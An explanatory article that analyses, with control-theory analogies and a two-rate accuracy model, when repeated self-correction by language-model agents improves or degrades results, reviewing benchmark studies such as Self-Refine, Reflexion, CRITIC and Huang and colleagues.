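# When repeated self-correction by AI agents makes results worse

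## Feedback loops and self-correcting agents

Self-correction is a procedure in which an AI program checks its own output, revises it based on what it finds, and checks again. These programs are mostly AI agents, which are large language models (systems such as Claude or GPT that generate text) with tools for searching files, running commands and editing documents. *Loop engineering*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, defines loops as "agents repeating cycles of work until a stop condition is met". Such a loop can fix faulty code without human help, but it can also damage correct work, alternate between two versions, or stop at a wrong answer that passes every check.

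Engineers had similar problems with steam governors, autopilots and heating systems long before language models, and they developed the mathematics of control theory to deal with them. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice of applying this theory to thinking machines back to the 1940s and to Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics in 1948 on the idea that systems regulate themselves through feedback.

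### The thermostat

A thermostat keeps a room at a chosen temperature, the set point, such as 20 °C. If the thermometer, which is the sensor, reads 17 °C, the error is the difference between the two, 3 degrees. The controller turns the error into an action, here with a switch that starts the heating. Engineers call the room and its heater the plant, meaning the thing being controlled. As the room warms, the reading rises and the error shrinks until the switch turns the heating off. The loop is closed because the result of each action becomes the input to the next. A heater on a timer runs in an open loop because the room's temperature doesn't affect when it switches on or off.

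Boyd's lecture slides, *Feedback control systems*, compare open-loop and closed-loop control using an electric heater that has to bring a plate to 150 °F. The open-loop version calculates its power by assuming that the surrounding air is at 70 °F. If the air is actually at 65 °F, the plate ends up 5 degrees too cold and stays there. The closed-loop version measures the plate's temperature and adds 10 watts for every degree below the target. The plate then ends up only 0.45 degrees too cold. This is the original error divided by 11, which is one plus the gain (the strength of the response to a given error).

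Feedback can also introduce an error when the sensor is wrong. If the air is back at 70 °F but the thermometer reads 5 degrees too high, the open-loop heater is unaffected because it doesn't use the thermometer. According to Boyd's equations, the closed-loop heater cuts its power to correct the apparent error, which leaves the plate about 4.5 degrees too cold while the thermometer reads within half a degree of 150. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a chapter summary from a control textbook's companion site, adds that badly used feedback can make a system unstable.

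### A coding agent in the same terms

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that when a user asks the company's coding agent to fix failing tests, it might run the test suite, read the error output, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them and run the tests again. Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) describes the loop in OpenAI's Codex. The model outputs a tool call, and the surrounding program executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call.

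Suppose a model has to write a function that counts the days between two dates. It writes the function and runs ten tests, two of which fail. Both failures involve a leap year, and the error message gives 366 as the expected value and 365 as the actual one. The model rewrites the line that handles February, runs the tests again, and stops when all ten pass. The table compares this loop with the thermostat and with a model that reviews its own answer without tests.

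| Control term | Thermostat | Coding agent with tests | Model reviewing its own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set point | 20 °C | Every test passes | An answer without mistakes |
| Sensor, or checker | Thermometer | Test suite | The model, prompted to look for faults |
| Error | Degrees below 20 | Failing tests and their messages | A written critique |
| Controller | Switch | The model, choosing what to change | The model, choosing what to change |
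| Plant | Room and heater | The model as writer, and its code | The model as writer, and its answer |

In the last column, one model fills three roles. Wu, Liu and Shu (2026) built a system on nearly this plan in *CyberCorrect*, with the text generator as the plant, an error detector as the sensor and a controller that turns each diagnosis into a repair instruction. GPT-4 writes the answer, rates its own confidence in each step and judges whether each step follows from the one before. The parts of a thermostat fail separately, so a cold room does not make the thermometer misread. A model that checks itself lacks this separation, and *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a critique based on the same misconception as the draft may merely rephrase the error. Anthropic recommends using a second agent with a fresh context for code review, arguing that it is less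 biased, but its guide gives no measurements.

Other mappings are also possible. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats the harness as the controller. The harness is the software around the model that assembles its prompts, runs its tools and decides when to retry or stop. The paper describes the model alone as open-loop, since it remembers nothing between calls except what the harness puts back into the prompt. It also reports that the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 45.9% of the software tasks in the benchmark SWE-bench Pro under one harness and 55.4% under another. The two harnesses presumably differ in much besides their feedback paths, so the comparison doesn't settle how much of the gain came from feedback. In a real agent, the model and the harness share the role of controller.

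### Retry, resampling and repair

An agent whose output fails a check can retry, resample or repair, terms that the literature uses loosely. A retry sends the same request again and accepts the result, which makes sense after a dropped connection or a garbled reply. Resampling makes a new attempt at the task, often several, and uses a checker or a vote to choose among them. Repair sends back the failed attempt, usually with feedback, and asks for an edit.

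Only repair feeds the output of one round into the next. The good parts of a draft can survive, but so can the bad ones, and a careless edit can break something that worked. Under resampling, the checker decides which attempt to keep and when to stop, but a bad draft doesn't affect the next one. Wu and colleagues include a baseline called "Naive-Retry" that asks the model to reconsider its answer. Because the old answer is still in the model's context, this is repair without a diagnosis.

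Three methods from 2023 made these loops common. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a single model writes a draft, comments on it and rewrites it for up to four rounds, with all the earlier drafts and comments in the prompt. Performance rose by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks. Self-Refine is the standard example of what researchers call intrinsic self-correction, in which the model is asked to review its own work and gets no outside information.

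*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that gives the model a memory of its failures. After a failed trial, the model writes a short note on what went wrong, which is added to the prompt for the next trial. In simulated household tasks, the environment resets each time, so the agent resamples with its notes in the prompt. In programming, the agent repairs its previous code, which it receives along with the results of unit tests it wrote itself.

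In *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023), the model gets outside information by consulting a search engine or running code before it criticises its answer, then corrects the answer and repeats. On 500 questions from HotpotQA, a set that requires combining several facts, ChatGPT's exact-match score rose from 32.7% to 40.3% within three rounds. With the same prompts but no search engine, the model had to make up its own evidence and the score reached only 33.1%, so nearly all of the gain came from the outside information. Gou and colleagues also compared correction with rejection sampling, which discards failed answers and draws new ones. Correction, applied only to answers already known to be wrong, did better in five of six comparisons and about one point worse in the sixth. Editing an answer can therefore work better than starting again, at least when correct answers are left alone.

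### Four outcomes that pass for divergence

People say that a loop "diverges" when more rounds make things worse. The word covers at least four different outcomes, with different causes.

Engineers say a feedback loop diverges when its error grows without limit. For example, an editor who must bring a 110-word paragraph to 100 words might cut 25 and end up 15 short, then add 37 and end up 22 over, so that each correction leaves a bigger error than the last. Only a quantity with no upper limit, such as length or the number of bugs, can keep growing like this. Accuracy can't diverge because the share of correct answers can't fall below zero.

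Repeated self-correction can lower an agent's accuracy across many tasks until it settles at a stable level. Each round fixes some wrong answers and breaks some correct ones. If the share of wrong answers fixed and the share of correct answers broken stay constant, accuracy moves toward the level where fixes and breakages are equal in number, which can be below where it started. Shinn and colleagues tested 50 hard Rust programming problems and found that a single attempt solved 60%, while their Reflexion agent without its unit tests solved 52%, because it could no longer tell when to stop and made harmful edits. The difference is four problems, and one final score can't show whether accuracy had levelled off.

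A heated room cycles when the radiators keep giving off heat after the thermostat switches them off, so the temperature swings past the set point and then back. Text cycles when a revision replaces version A with version B and a later one restores A. Wu and colleagues counted a run as oscillating if the final answer matched the one from two rounds earlier and differed from the one in between. This happened in 14.5% of their 440 tasks when the model was simply asked to reconsider, in 11.2% under Self-Refine and in 3.6% under their own system. With a limit of three revisions, however, an endless cycle can't be distinguished from a single change of mind and back. Cycling can also occur while accuracy stays steady. If ten answers in a hundred turn from right to wrong in every round and ten others turn from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same even though twenty answers have changed.

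The last outcome, settling on a wrong answer, looks the same as success within the loop, because in both cases the checker finds nothing to correct and the output stops changing. In Self-Refine's mathematics task, ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, and accuracy rose only from 74.8% to 75.0%. About a quarter of the first answers were wrong, so even if the other 6% of cases were all wrong answers, ChatGPT approved roughly three quarters of its mistakes.

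On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, Reflexion scored 77.1%, compared with 80.1% for a single attempt. Shinn and colleagues blame the tests that the model wrote for itself. On MBPP, 16.3% of the programs that passed these tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval, a similar benchmark where Reflexion gained 11 points. These false passes can explain why Reflexion didn't raise the MBPP score, but not why the score fell, because a wrong first program that passed would also have counted as wrong in a single attempt. If the drop is more than chance, needless repairs to correct programs are the more likely cause, since 59% of the programs that failed the self-written tests were correct.

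### What the analogy takes for granted

A thermostat measures error as a number. An error of 1.5 degrees is half as bad as one of 3 degrees, so the controller can scale its response. Zhang and colleagues apply the same idea to agents, calling a run stable if its expected distance from the goal never increases. They leave the measure of distance to be chosen for each task, and there may be no obvious one for an essay, a plan or a half-finished proof.

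Wu and colleagues calculate a severity score from signs that a model's answer may be wrong. In one of their examples, a shop takes 20% off a price and then 15% off the reduced price. Asked for the total discount, the model answers 35%, but the correct answer is 32%. Three of five sampled solutions agree, which gives a disagreement of 0.4. The model's confidence in the faulty step is 35 out of 100, which gives a doubt of 0.65. The logic check flags the step, which counts as 1. With the system's weights, the severity is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.35 × 0.65 + 0.25 × 1, or about 0.64. The score does not depend on the 3-point difference between 35% and 32%, so an answer of 90% with the same votes, confidence and logic flag would also score 0.64. The score may be useful for deciding whether to revise an answer, but it indicates little about how far the answer is from correct.

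Some writing tasks have an exact error, such as a paragraph that is 30 words over its limit, but the model still has to turn that number into an edit. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) isolates this step by examining whether models respond differently when given the same draft and the same exact feedback.

Control theory's simplest results also assume steady dynamics, meaning that the system responds to an error in the same kind of way in round five as in round one. This is doubtful for agents, partly because the prompt grows with every tool call, and Codex replaces it with a condensed version once it passes a threshold. The easy mistakes may also be fixed first, leaving harder ones for later rounds. In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of language models in physical control systems, Du and Chan (2026) stress that identical prompts can yield different outputs and that the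 models have no inherent stability properties. They propose that the model set goals and limits while a conventional controller runs the fast loop, but a self-correcting agent normally has no such second controller.

*Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* (2026) makes the steadiness assumption explicit. It treats self-refinement as a contraction, meaning that each round shrinks the distance to some fixed final draft by at least a constant factor until only random variation remains. That final draft need not be correct. The paper presents contraction as a sufficient condition that it has not independently verified. It proposes testing this directly by refining several different first drafts of the same task and measuring whether they draw closer together at the predicted rate.

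## When each round fixes more than it breaks

When a self-correction loop fixes some answers and breaks others, its accuracy settles at a level that depends on two rates. The repair rate, α, is the probability that one round of revision corrects a wrong answer. The damage rate, β, is the probability that one round makes a correct answer wrong. If both rates stay constant, they also determine how quickly accuracy reaches that level.

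### The accuracy ceiling

Suppose each round of revision fixes 20% of a model's wrong answers (α = 0.20) and breaks 5% of its correct ones (β = 0.05). If the model starts with 90 of 100 answers correct, one round breaks 4.5 answers on average and fixes 2, so accuracy falls to 87.5%. If it starts with 50 correct, one round breaks 2.5 on average and fixes 10, so accuracy rises to 57.5%.

After any round, the correct answers that survived make up (1 − β) × current accuracy, and the repaired ones make up α × (1 − current accuracy). Adding the two gives the general rule:

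next accuracy = α + (1 − α − β) × current accuracy

Accuracy stops changing when it reaches α/(α + β), the accuracy ceiling. In the example, this is 0.20/0.25, or 80%. At that level, out of 100 answers, each round fixes 4 of the 20 wrong ones and breaks 4 of the 80 correct ones. For a model that starts above 80%, the ceiling is a lower limit, because accuracy falls towards it.

Subtracting the ceiling from both sides of the rule shows the speed of approach. Each round multiplies the distance from the ceiling by 1 − α − β, here 0.75, so after t rounds:

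accuracy = ceiling + (1 − α − β)^t × (starting accuracy − ceiling)

| Round | Start at 90% | Start at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| 2 | 85.6% | 63.1% |
| 3 | 84.2% | 67.3% |
| 5 | 82.4% | 72.9% |
| 10 | 80.6% | 78.3% |

The ceiling depends on the ratio of the two rates, and how quickly the loop approaches it depends on their sum. With α = 0.04 and β = 0.01, the ceiling is still 80%, but halving the distance to it takes about 14 rounds instead of two or three. A short experiment on such a model would show almost no change, so researchers could easily miss the ceiling.

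### The break-even condition

One round changes accuracy by α × (1 − accuracy) − β × accuracy. The change is positive only if

α/β > accuracy/(1 − accuracy)

Rearranging this gives accuracy < α/(α + β), so a round helps exactly when the model starts below its ceiling. In the example, α/β is 4. That is enough at 50% accuracy, where the required ratio is 1, but not at 90%, where it is 9, or at 95%, where it is 19. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that at 95% accuracy no repair rate can make up for a damage rate above 1 in 19, because even fixing every wrong answer would not replace the correct answers lost.

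Published measurements show how much the starting point matters. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, asked 11 models the same questions a second time with their first answers in view. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted repaired and damaged answers for 29 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The table shows some of their results converted into α and β, along with the ceiling these rates imply. GSM8K is a set of school-level math word problems, and BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about a passage.

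| Model and task | Start | α | β | Ceiling | After one round | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, GSM8K | 71.0% | 44.9% | 8.3% | 84% | 78.1% | Yang and colleagues |
| GPT-4 Turbo, GSM8K | 93.6% | 23.9% | 3.2% | 88% | 92.1% | Yang and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 65% | 43.0% | Zhang |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 87% | 88.2% | Zhang |
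| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 94% | 87.6% | Zhang |

GPT-4 Turbo changed a smaller share of its correct answers to wrong ones than Llama3-8B did, but it still lost accuracy because it had so few wrong answers to fix. The two Llama-3.1 models each fixed 35.0% of their wrong answers. The smaller model changed correct answers to wrong ones at more than three times the larger model's rate, yet it gained 25.5 points while the larger model lost about one.

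The 17.4% starting score is suspiciously low for a model of that kind, given that the older Llama3-8B scored 71.0% on the same benchmark. Zhang counts an answer as wrong if the program cannot extract it from the text, so some of the 381 "repairs" may have fixed the format rather than the arithmetic.

Models often start above their ceiling. In Zhang's data, one round of revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, a test of causal reasoning. Phi-4-reasoning-plus was almost exactly at its ceiling on GSM8K. It fixed 27 answers and broke 31, so its number of correct answers fell from 1,220 to 1,216.

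The wording of the request can change the ceiling too. Yang and colleagues gave Llama3-8B a prompt that pushed it to look for errors. On GSM8K, its repair rate rose only from 44.9% to 47.9%, while its damage rate rose from 8.3% to 22.3%. These rates put the ceiling at 68%, below the model's starting accuracy of 71%. A prompt that encouraged confidence cut the repair rate to 32.9% and the damage rate to 6.5%, which left the ceiling at about 84%.

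### Why accuracy does not diverge

Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, call the break-even condition a "stability threshold", but control engineers usually mean something else by stability. They call a linear loop stable if it returns to its resting level after a disturbance. That depends on the factor that multiplies the distance from that level in each round, not on where the loop starts. Here the factor is 1 − α − β. Since α and β are probabilities, it always lies between −1 and 1, so the distance from the ceiling can never grow. With α = 0.20 and β = 0.05, the "stability threshold" would class the same loop as stable at 50% accuracy and unstable at 90%, although both runs converge on 80%. The threshold does show whether the next round will raise or lower accuracy, which a user deciding on one more round still needs to know.

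The loop doesn't converge at the two extremes either. If both rates are 0, the factor is 1 and accuracy stays the same. Zhang recorded such a case on GSM8K, where revision neither fixed nor broke any of OLMo-3-7B's answers, leaving the same 533 correct. If both rates are 1, the factor is −1 and every answer flips between right and wrong each round.

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B on examples in which the first answer was always wrong, so the model learned to change whatever answer it saw. On BoolQ, a yes-or-no benchmark, it fixed 98.9% of its wrong answers but broke 98.7% of its correct ones, and accuracy fell from 58.8% to 41.5%. If these rates held, a second round would raise accuracy to about 58.4% and a third would lower it again, with the swings around 50% shrinking very slowly.

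Such swings require α + β to exceed 1. In most measured loops the sum is well below 1, so the factor is positive. The distance from the ceiling can then shrink but not change sign, so accuracy can climb or sink towards the ceiling but can't rise and then fall. If accuracy in such a loop does peak and then decline by more than sampling noise, the rates must have changed along the way.

### Testing the formula over several rounds

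The assumption of constant rates is the part that needs evidence, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, set out to test it. They write the accuracy after t rounds as

Acc_t = Upp − α^t × (Upp − Acc_0)

This is the formula above in different symbols. Upp is the ceiling, and Acc_0 is the starting accuracy. Their α is the factor 1 − α − β in the notation above, where α is the repair rate and β is the damage rate. They call the repair rate the critique score (CS), and their confidence level (CL) is one minus the damage rate. Their ceiling, CS/(1 − CL + CS), is therefore α/(α + β) in the notation above.

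Yang and colleagues tested eight models on eight benchmarks, though not in every combination. They estimated the rates from a single round, used them to predict how accuracy would change, and compared the prediction with the accuracy they measured over five rounds. In each round, the model saw the question and its latest answer but none of the earlier ones. They plotted the predicted and measured curves, which lie close together, but gave no numerical measure of the fit. For Llama3-8B, they also plotted the two rates round by round and found them nearly constant.

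This test is fairly easy to pass. The first round fits almost automatically because the rates come from it, and accuracy often changes little afterward. For example, in the 2024 figures for Llama3-8B on GSM8K, accuracy is only about 6 points below the ceiling after one round. Many smooth curves that level off would look similar over the remaining four rounds.

A second experiment produced larger changes in accuracy. Yang and colleagues planted correct or wrong first answers so that Llama3-8B started at 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% accuracy. Accuracy converged to the same level from every start, as the formula predicts. This is good evidence that the starting accuracy doesn't determine the final accuracy, but weaker evidence that one pair of rates describes all the questions. If the rates differed between questions, each question would still converge to its own level from any start, so the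 average would also converge to the same level.

They also found that Llama3-8B approached its ceiling noticeably faster than Qwen2.5-7B. At the 2024 rates for GSM8K, five rounds would leave Llama3-8B with about 2% of its original distance to its ceiling and Qwen2.5-7B with 44%. Qwen2.5-7B has the higher ceiling, 96% against 84%, because it almost never changes a correct answer to a wrong one.

The formula also predicts declines. When the researchers added "Are you sure?" to the prompt, Llama3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K fell round by round and then levelled off, as the formula predicts when the ceiling is below the starting accuracy. They also simulated a perfect checker by freezing each answer once it was correct. This sets β to 0 and the ceiling to 100%, so accuracy after t rounds becomes 1 − (1 − α)^t × (1 − starting accuracy). The measured accuracy again followed the prediction. In practice,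 accuracy could reach 100% only if the model had some chance, however small, of solving every question.

In the theory of Yang and colleagues, any pair of constant rates implies a ceiling, but the ceiling doesn't have to be low. The low ceilings they found come from the models they tested, the latest of which date from 2024. Their conclusion that the theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction" therefore goes further than the mathematics supports.

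### Questions with different rates

In *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) apply the same two-rate model to one question at a time and reach a more hopeful conclusion. They ran a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. In each round, the model checked its solution and then wrote a new one, whatever the check found. After many rounds, average accuracy rose from 82.8% to 89.3% on the 2024 problems and from 74.4% to 83.4% on the 2025 ones.

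They focused mainly on nine problems that the model could not solve even by majority vote over 128 separate attempts. For these they ran 64 copies of the loop in parallel for up to 80 rounds and took a vote among the results, which was correct on five of the nine. They argue that if α exceeds β on a question, its ceiling is above 50%, so most of the copies will eventually be correct and a vote will find the answer. Even a ceiling below 50% can be enough, because the correct copies give the same answer while the wrong ones tend to give different answers.

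An α greater than β is not enough to break even. The model in the earlier example has an α four times its β and still loses accuracy when it starts at 90%. Hard problems are more favorable because the model starts near 0%, where almost any repair rate improves accuracy. But self-correction on them can be slow and expensive. Average accuracy on the hardest problems was still rising after 80 rounds, and one of these problems took about 10 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

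Of the five solved problems, two converged quickly to a high share of correct solutions, two converged quickly but kept many wrong ones, and one improved very slowly. A benchmark average combines these patterns, so its overall rates can change even if the rates for each question stay constant.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions of two kinds. On the first 50, it starts with 20 correct answers, fixes half of the wrong ones in each round and never breaks a correct one. On the other 50, it starts with every answer correct, breaks 5% of the correct ones in each round and never fixes them. Total accuracy starts at 70% and over five rounds goes to 82.5%, 87.6%, 89.1%, 88.9% and 87.8%. The model behaves the same way throughout, but accuracy peaks in the third round because the mix of wrong answers changes. In the first round, all the wrong answers are easy to fix, and the model fixes 50% of them.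 By the fourth round, most are ones it never fixes, so it fixes only 17% of the total.

Real loops show such peaks. The system in *CellMaster* (2026) uses a language model to label cell types in biological samples and repeatedly revises its labels. In eight-round runs on three datasets, accuracy peaked between the third and fifth rounds and then declined. The paper attributes the decline, much as in the example, to the agent re-examining a shrinking set of ambiguous cells after the clear groups have settled. It adds that further rounds without new evidence may amplify misleading signals, which would be a change in the model's behaviour and not only in the mix of cells it re-examines. An accuracy curve alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

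*Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) tested up to three correction rounds on six benchmarks and found a smaller peak. When each new answer replaced the old one, Qwen3-8B did best after the second round and slightly worse after the third, while Qwen3-4B kept improving. The drop is small enough that it could be chance. Both models gained most in the first round, which would also happen if the rates of fixing and breaking answers stayed constant.

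The repair rate can also fall because the remaining errors are harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model corrected 20% of its errors in the first round and then levelled off. If it had kept fixing 20% of the remaining errors each round without breaking any correct answers, the total would have reached 49% by the third round. GPT-3.5 and Claude continued to improve through the third round, to 68% and 61%. The paper's "error depth hypothesis" is that stronger models make fewer but deeper mistakes, in how they set up the problem. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek's. If the hypothesis is right, strong models gain less from self-correction because they have fewer errors to fix and fix a smaller share of them.

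*Refining Over Resampling* (2026) tracks how many questions go from wrong to right and from right to wrong in each round, as shares of all questions. The difference between these shares is the exact change in accuracy, but comparing the shares across rounds doesn't test whether α and β are constant, because the shares would shift even at constant rates. With α = 0.20 and β = 0.05, a model that starts at 50% accuracy repairs 10 answers in a hundred in the first round and 8.5 in the second, because there are fewer left to repair. Finding α requires dividing the number of repaired answers by the number that were wrong at the start of that round.

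### The paired audit

The two-rate rule holds exactly for a single round that has already taken place, whatever the model did, because it only counts answers. Reitich turns this into a method called the paired audit. It scores the same tasks before and after one specified model call, using the same pass-or-fail rule, and counts how many answers the call corrected and how many it corrupted. The first answer may come from the model used for that call or from a different one.

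In his main example, one model wrote worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems, and another model solved the same problems with those solutions in its prompt. Llama 3.2 got 419 right on its own. With Mistral's solutions, it corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but corrupted 114 of its correct ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When Reitich reversed the roles, Mistral got 173 right on its own. With Llama's solutions, it corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and corrupted only 10 correct ones, which raised its accuracy from 34.6% to 85.2%.

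Each model's accuracy moved a long way towards that of the model whose work it had read. After reading Llama's work, Mistral got 426 answers correct, slightly more than the 419 Llama got alone. These results suggest that the models often followed the solution they had read, though the counts can't show why any particular answer changed. The rates depend on the combination of models, prompt and tasks, so they can't be attributed to either model alone.

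Most published studies give only accuracy before and after revision, which isn't enough to work out exactly how often a model fixes wrong answers and breaks correct ones. Reitich calculates the possible ranges from figures that Huang and colleagues published for GPT-4 on 200 GSM8K problems. After one round of self-correction without outside help, the number of correct answers fell from 191 to 183, so GPT-4 broke eight more answers than it fixed. Since only nine were wrong at first, it fixed between 0 and 9 and broke between 8 and 17.

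These bounds put the damage rate between 4% and 9%, but the repair rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. The ceiling could therefore be anywhere from 0% to about 92%, so the published totals are almost no help in predicting the results of further rounds. Knowing the procedure can narrow the range. In a second test by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4 revised only answers already known to be wrong, and its score rose from 191 to 195. Since it could not break any correct answers, it must have fixed exactly four.

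### Reusing the rates

Rates from past tasks are useful for deciding on another round only if they hold for new tasks. Reitich tested this with three sets of computer-generated arithmetic problems at five depths, where depth is the number of levels of nested operations. He estimated the rates on two sets and used them to predict accuracy on the third, with Mistral reading Llama's solutions. When the third set had the same mix of depths as the other two, predictions from a single pair of rates for all problems were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points.

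That result is partly due to errors at different depths cancelling out. When he reweighted the third set so that all problems had the same depth, the average error rose to 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each depth cut it to 3.8 points. So a team that measures α and β on a mix of easy and hard tasks can get a good forecast for a similar mix but a poor one for the hard tasks alone.

Natural problems aren't labeled by depth. On GSM8K, Reitich tried six visible features, including question length and number of sentences, in a setting where one model chose between two answers from another. None clearly separated the problems into groups with different rates. The number of sentences worked best, but he selected it after looking at all six, so that result needs a fresh test.

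Changing the prompt can alter the rates even when the tasks stay the same. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 of its own Python programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. When the prompt also included material written by Mistral, it broke 100, which raised the damage rate from 7.8% to 28.0%. The experiment used only working programs, so it can't show whether the extra material would have helped repair faulty ones.

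The order of the material also affects the repair and damage rates. In another test, a model chose among four candidate answers to each of 200 questions, with the original answer listed first. Shuffling the same four candidates raised the repair rate from 26% to 35% and the damage rate from 2% to 8%. Accuracy fell from 79.5% to 77.0%, a difference of only five questions, although the way the model chose changed much more. An agent's prompt grows as it works, so its repair and damage rates may also change from round to round.

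Repeating the two-rate rule over several rounds also assumes that only the current state of an answer matters, so an answer that was right from the beginning must be as likely to break as one the model has just repaired. Reitich tested this assumption with two different operations in a row. Mistral solved each problem with Llama's solution in its prompt, and then a third model, Qwen 2.5, checked the answer and replaced it if it seemed wrong. He compared the measured effect of the two steps with the effect calculated by combining their individual rates.

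When he used the same problems throughout, the two agreed fairly closely on average, although in one group a probability was off by 13 percentage points. Forecasts for new problems were less reliable. Rates combined across all groups overestimated final accuracy by 12 points on pairs of linear equations and 11 points on the deepest arithmetic problems. With separate rates for each group, the errors fell to 2 and 6 points. Tracking only whether the current answer is right is therefore workable over two steps, but the test doesn't cover a long loop in which the same model revises its own work.

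## What happens when a model checks its own answers

The best-known evidence that models can make their own answers worse comes from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In the study's main test of intrinsic self-correction, each model answered a question, reviewed its answer and wrote feedback, then answered again given that feedback. GPT-4 answered 191 of 200 GSM8K problems correctly at first, 183 after one round of self-correction and 178 after two.

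GPT-4 had only nine wrong answers to fix, so to break even it would have needed to correct wrong answers at about 21 times the rate at which it spoiled correct ones. Weaker models had far more wrong answers to fix and still got worse. Llama-2 70B fell from 62.0% to 43.5% on GSM8K in one round, so it changed at least 29% of its correct answers to wrong ones. GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, so it spoiled at least about half of its correct answers.

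Earlier studies had reported large gains on the same benchmarks, but they had used the answer key to decide when to stop. This procedure also raised GPT-4's GSM8K score to 195 and GPT-3.5's CommonsenseQA score to 89.7%. Random guessing with the key would do almost as well on CommonsenseQA. Each question has five options, so a program that tried two of the four remaining options at random would fix half of the wrong answers and reach about 88%.

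Huang and colleagues also found that some gains from self-correction came from a poor first prompt. One task in Self-Refine required a text that included a given list of concepts. When they stated this requirement clearly at the start, the first drafts scored 81.8%, up from 53.0%, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1%. They also compared debate with majority voting on GSM8K, using nine GPT-3.5 responses per question for each method. Debate between copies of the model scored 83.0%, while a majority vote over separate answers scored 88.2%.

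Their main explanation for the losses is that models can't properly judge whether their own reasoning is correct. But a model can correct a wrong answer without recognizing that it is wrong. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, a Claude model recognized only 15 of its 148 wrong solutions as wrong but corrected 43. It probably solved some problems again from scratch without first finding the mistake.

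Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, reviewed the literature up to May 2024. After discounting experiments that relied on answer keys or started from needlessly weak first answers, they found no reliable evidence that prompting alone lets a model improve its best first answer on general tasks. The exceptions were tasks unusually well suited to self-correction, such as those whose answers split into parts that the model can check one by one. They also concluded that self-correction works with reliable outside feedback or after large-scale fine-tuning, and that getting good feedback is a bigger obstacle than rewriting the answer.

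### Neutral prompts and temperature

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, attribute much of the problem of worse results after self-correction to the test procedure. In one of their examples, a model correctly answers that a snake in tall grass would be in a field. When prompted to find problems with this answer, the model points out that snakes also live elsewhere and changes its answer to a tropical forest. When asked instead whether the answer is the most appropriate one, the model keeps it.

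They are also concerned about temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. If a model assigns an 80% probability to the verdict that its answer is right, then at temperature 1 it rejects the answer one time in five. At temperature 0, it always picks the more likely verdict and keeps the answer. This prevents the model from rejecting correct answers by chance, but it also preserves any wrong answer that the model rates as probably right.

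With neutral prompts at temperature 0, GPT-3.5 improved from 75.92% to 76.49% on CommonsenseQA in the best of four set-ups, a gain of seven questions out of 1,221. In another set-up it lost about as many, so this is weak evidence that the model can correct itself. More strikingly, the 38-point loss that Huang and colleagues recorded on the same benchmark disappeared with neutral prompts.

Some models lose accuracy even with a neutral prompt and a temperature of 0. Huang and colleagues had already run two models at that temperature with a prompt that asked them to verify whether the answer was correct. GPT-4 Turbo got only one fewer of 200 GSM8K problems right. Llama-2's accuracy fell from 62.0% to 58.0% after one round and to 41.5% after two. Zhang later gave 11 open-weight models five revision prompts for the same first answers on BoolQ. Average accuracy fell under all five, and fell least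 under the neutral prompt. Prompts that pushed harder for a new answer increased the number of correct answers changed to wrong ones by more than they increased the number of wrong answers corrected.

### A damage rate near zero

Liu and Meng tested more recent models on GSM8K, MATH (competition problems) and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer). OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 and o4-mini did not change. GPT-5 and four others lost accuracy. (The abstract gives the total as seven models, but these results cover eight.) Damage rates were below 0.5% for the three models that did not lose accuracy and above 0.5% for the other five.

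Whether self-correction helps depends on a model's starting accuracy, its repair rate and its damage rate. The repair rate is the share of wrong answers it fixes, and the damage rate is the share of correct answers it makes wrong. Because the tolerable damage rate varies with the other two, the break-even condition doesn't imply a fixed boundary between beneficial and harmful self-correction, though Liu and Meng describe a sharp one at a damage rate of about 0.5%. Llama3-8B gained accuracy on GSM8K despite a damage rate of 8.3%. A boundary near 0.5% is plausible for strong models that repair little. For example, a model that starts at 90% accuracy and fixes 5% of its errors breaks even at a damage rate of about 0.56%.

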